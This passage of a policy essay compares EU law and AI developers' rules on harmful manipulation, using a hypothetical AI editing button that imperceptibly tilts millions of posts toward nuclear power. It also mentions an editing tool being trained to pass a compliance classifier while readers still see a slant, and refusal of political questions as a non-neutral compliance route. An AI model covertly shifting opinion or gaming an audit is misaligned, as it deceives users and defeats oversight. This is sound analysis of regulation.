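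The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. The code's description of this risk covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and specifically mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect. OpenAI signed the code a few months after it removed persuasion from its own framework, so it must again assess this risk, now under an external commitment.

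The code is the only one of these European rules that directly asks developers to consider the beliefs of a large population. However, its use of the word "strategic" implies that somebody has a plan. Each developer also proposes its own levels of acceptable risk, so it could choose a numerical limit on persuasion, but the code doesn't supply one.

### A tool that tilts every post

Suppose a social network with 50 million monthly users in the EU offers a button that improves posts. Each edit keeps the author's position and adds no false claims, but it moves the opinion the post expresses by 0.02 towards nuclear power on the scale from 0 to 1. If everyone uses the button, everyone has a stubbornness of 0.1 and each person gives as much attention as they receive, the averaging rule eventually moves mean opinion by 0.18, for example from 0.4 to 0.58 in one country.

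| Rule | What it limits | Who checks | Does it catch the tilt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | A reply, treated as a policy towards everyone who sends a similar message | Anthropic | Only if the model can detect it |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Mostly single exchanges | OpenAI, and outside auditors who test the models | Only if it counts as failing to do what the user wanted |
| Google's manipulation threshold | The persuasive ability of a model | Google | No |
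| AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative practice that affects a person or group | National authorities | Probably not |
| Code of Practice | The systemic risk from a large model | The developer and the EU's AI Office | Probably not, without a plan behind it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | The risks from a large platform | The platform, its auditors and the Commission | Possibly |

People who asked for their posts to be better written and got a different opinion may have the simplest complaint, because faithfulness to what the user wants is the first value in the new Model Spec. But no user would notice a change of 0.02, and most people in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues kept the AI's wording. Each user could be content with an edit even as the edits together shifted public opinion across the country.

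Article 34 is the most promising legal route because it covers the platform as a whole rather than individual posts. It still wouldn't stop the tilt automatically. The platform would have to identify the risk and take reasonable measures against it, and it could conclude in its own assessment that 0.02 is too small to matter. An auditor who knew about amplification could challenge that conclusion. If users instead pasted their drafts into a separate app with only five million users, Article 34 wouldn't apply to the app, even if the edited posts ended up on the same network.

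The regulator would also have to explain why the change is negative. Not everyone would consider a shift towards nuclear power harmful, and some governments would welcome it. The better objection is that a company moved public opinion, in whichever direction, without telling anyone, but neither law is written in those terms.

### Should there be a number?

A numerical limit would settle several of these disputes. In the example, neither the platform nor its auditor knows whether a tilt of 0.02 is allowed. If the law set a limit of 0.002 on the average signed push, both could find out by scoring a sample of edits. OpenAI defends its written rules on similar grounds, arguing that a clear public target lets people tell whether a behaviour is a fault or deliberate. Precision matters more when fines are large, because a company that can't predict how a court will read "appreciably" may ignore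 the rule or avoid politics altogether.

European law already uses a crude threshold of 45 million users, which makes it clear which platforms have to comply, even though the danger doesn't begin at exactly that number. WhatsApp's forwarding limits are equally arbitrary, and software enforces them without anyone having to judge a message. Both rules work because users and forwards can be counted. Opinion change is much harder to measure, and checking a cap of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale could take more than a million participants for a single topic.

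The more serious objection is that a cap on influence restricts honest information. True claims shift opinion too, so under such a cap an assistant could break the law by correcting a rumour about a reactor accident. Its operator could comply most easily by making it refuse political questions, but refusal isn't neutral. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", since it favours whatever people already believe.

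Somebody would also have to choose the baseline. If a ministry that wants more reactors defines a neutral answer about nuclear power, the cap becomes a way to suppress its critics. A later government could move the baseline. If the companies chose it instead, a handful of firms would decide what counts as neutral for everyone, without having to win an election. OpenAI says it doesn't want to judge morality "at a very broad level", which is one reason it gives for having models follow instructions instead of pursuing the company's idea of the public good.

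These objections are much weaker for tools that edit. The baseline is the author's own draft, so no official has to decide what a neutral post about nuclear power would be. The limit doesn't restrict what anyone may say, because an author who wants a warmer post can ask for one, and the regulator can leave such requests out of the sample. Checking compliance also takes little data. If the changes from single edits have a standard deviation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, about 6,000 edits are enough to estimate the average to within 0.005, which is precise enough to detect a tilt of 0.02. Someone other than the company would have to design the test, because the company could otherwise train the tool to satisfy one particular classifier while readers still saw a slant.

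A chatbot that answers questions has no draft to compare its answers with, so a strict cap on its influence would reopen the argument about what counts as neutral. A limit could still trigger an inquiry instead of a penalty. If an independent trial found that an assistant moved people on a contested issue by more than a set amount, the company would have to publish the result and explain it. A company whose assistant had corrected a false rumour would have a good explanation. But a company can find an explanation for almost any result, and someone would still have to decide which ones to accept.
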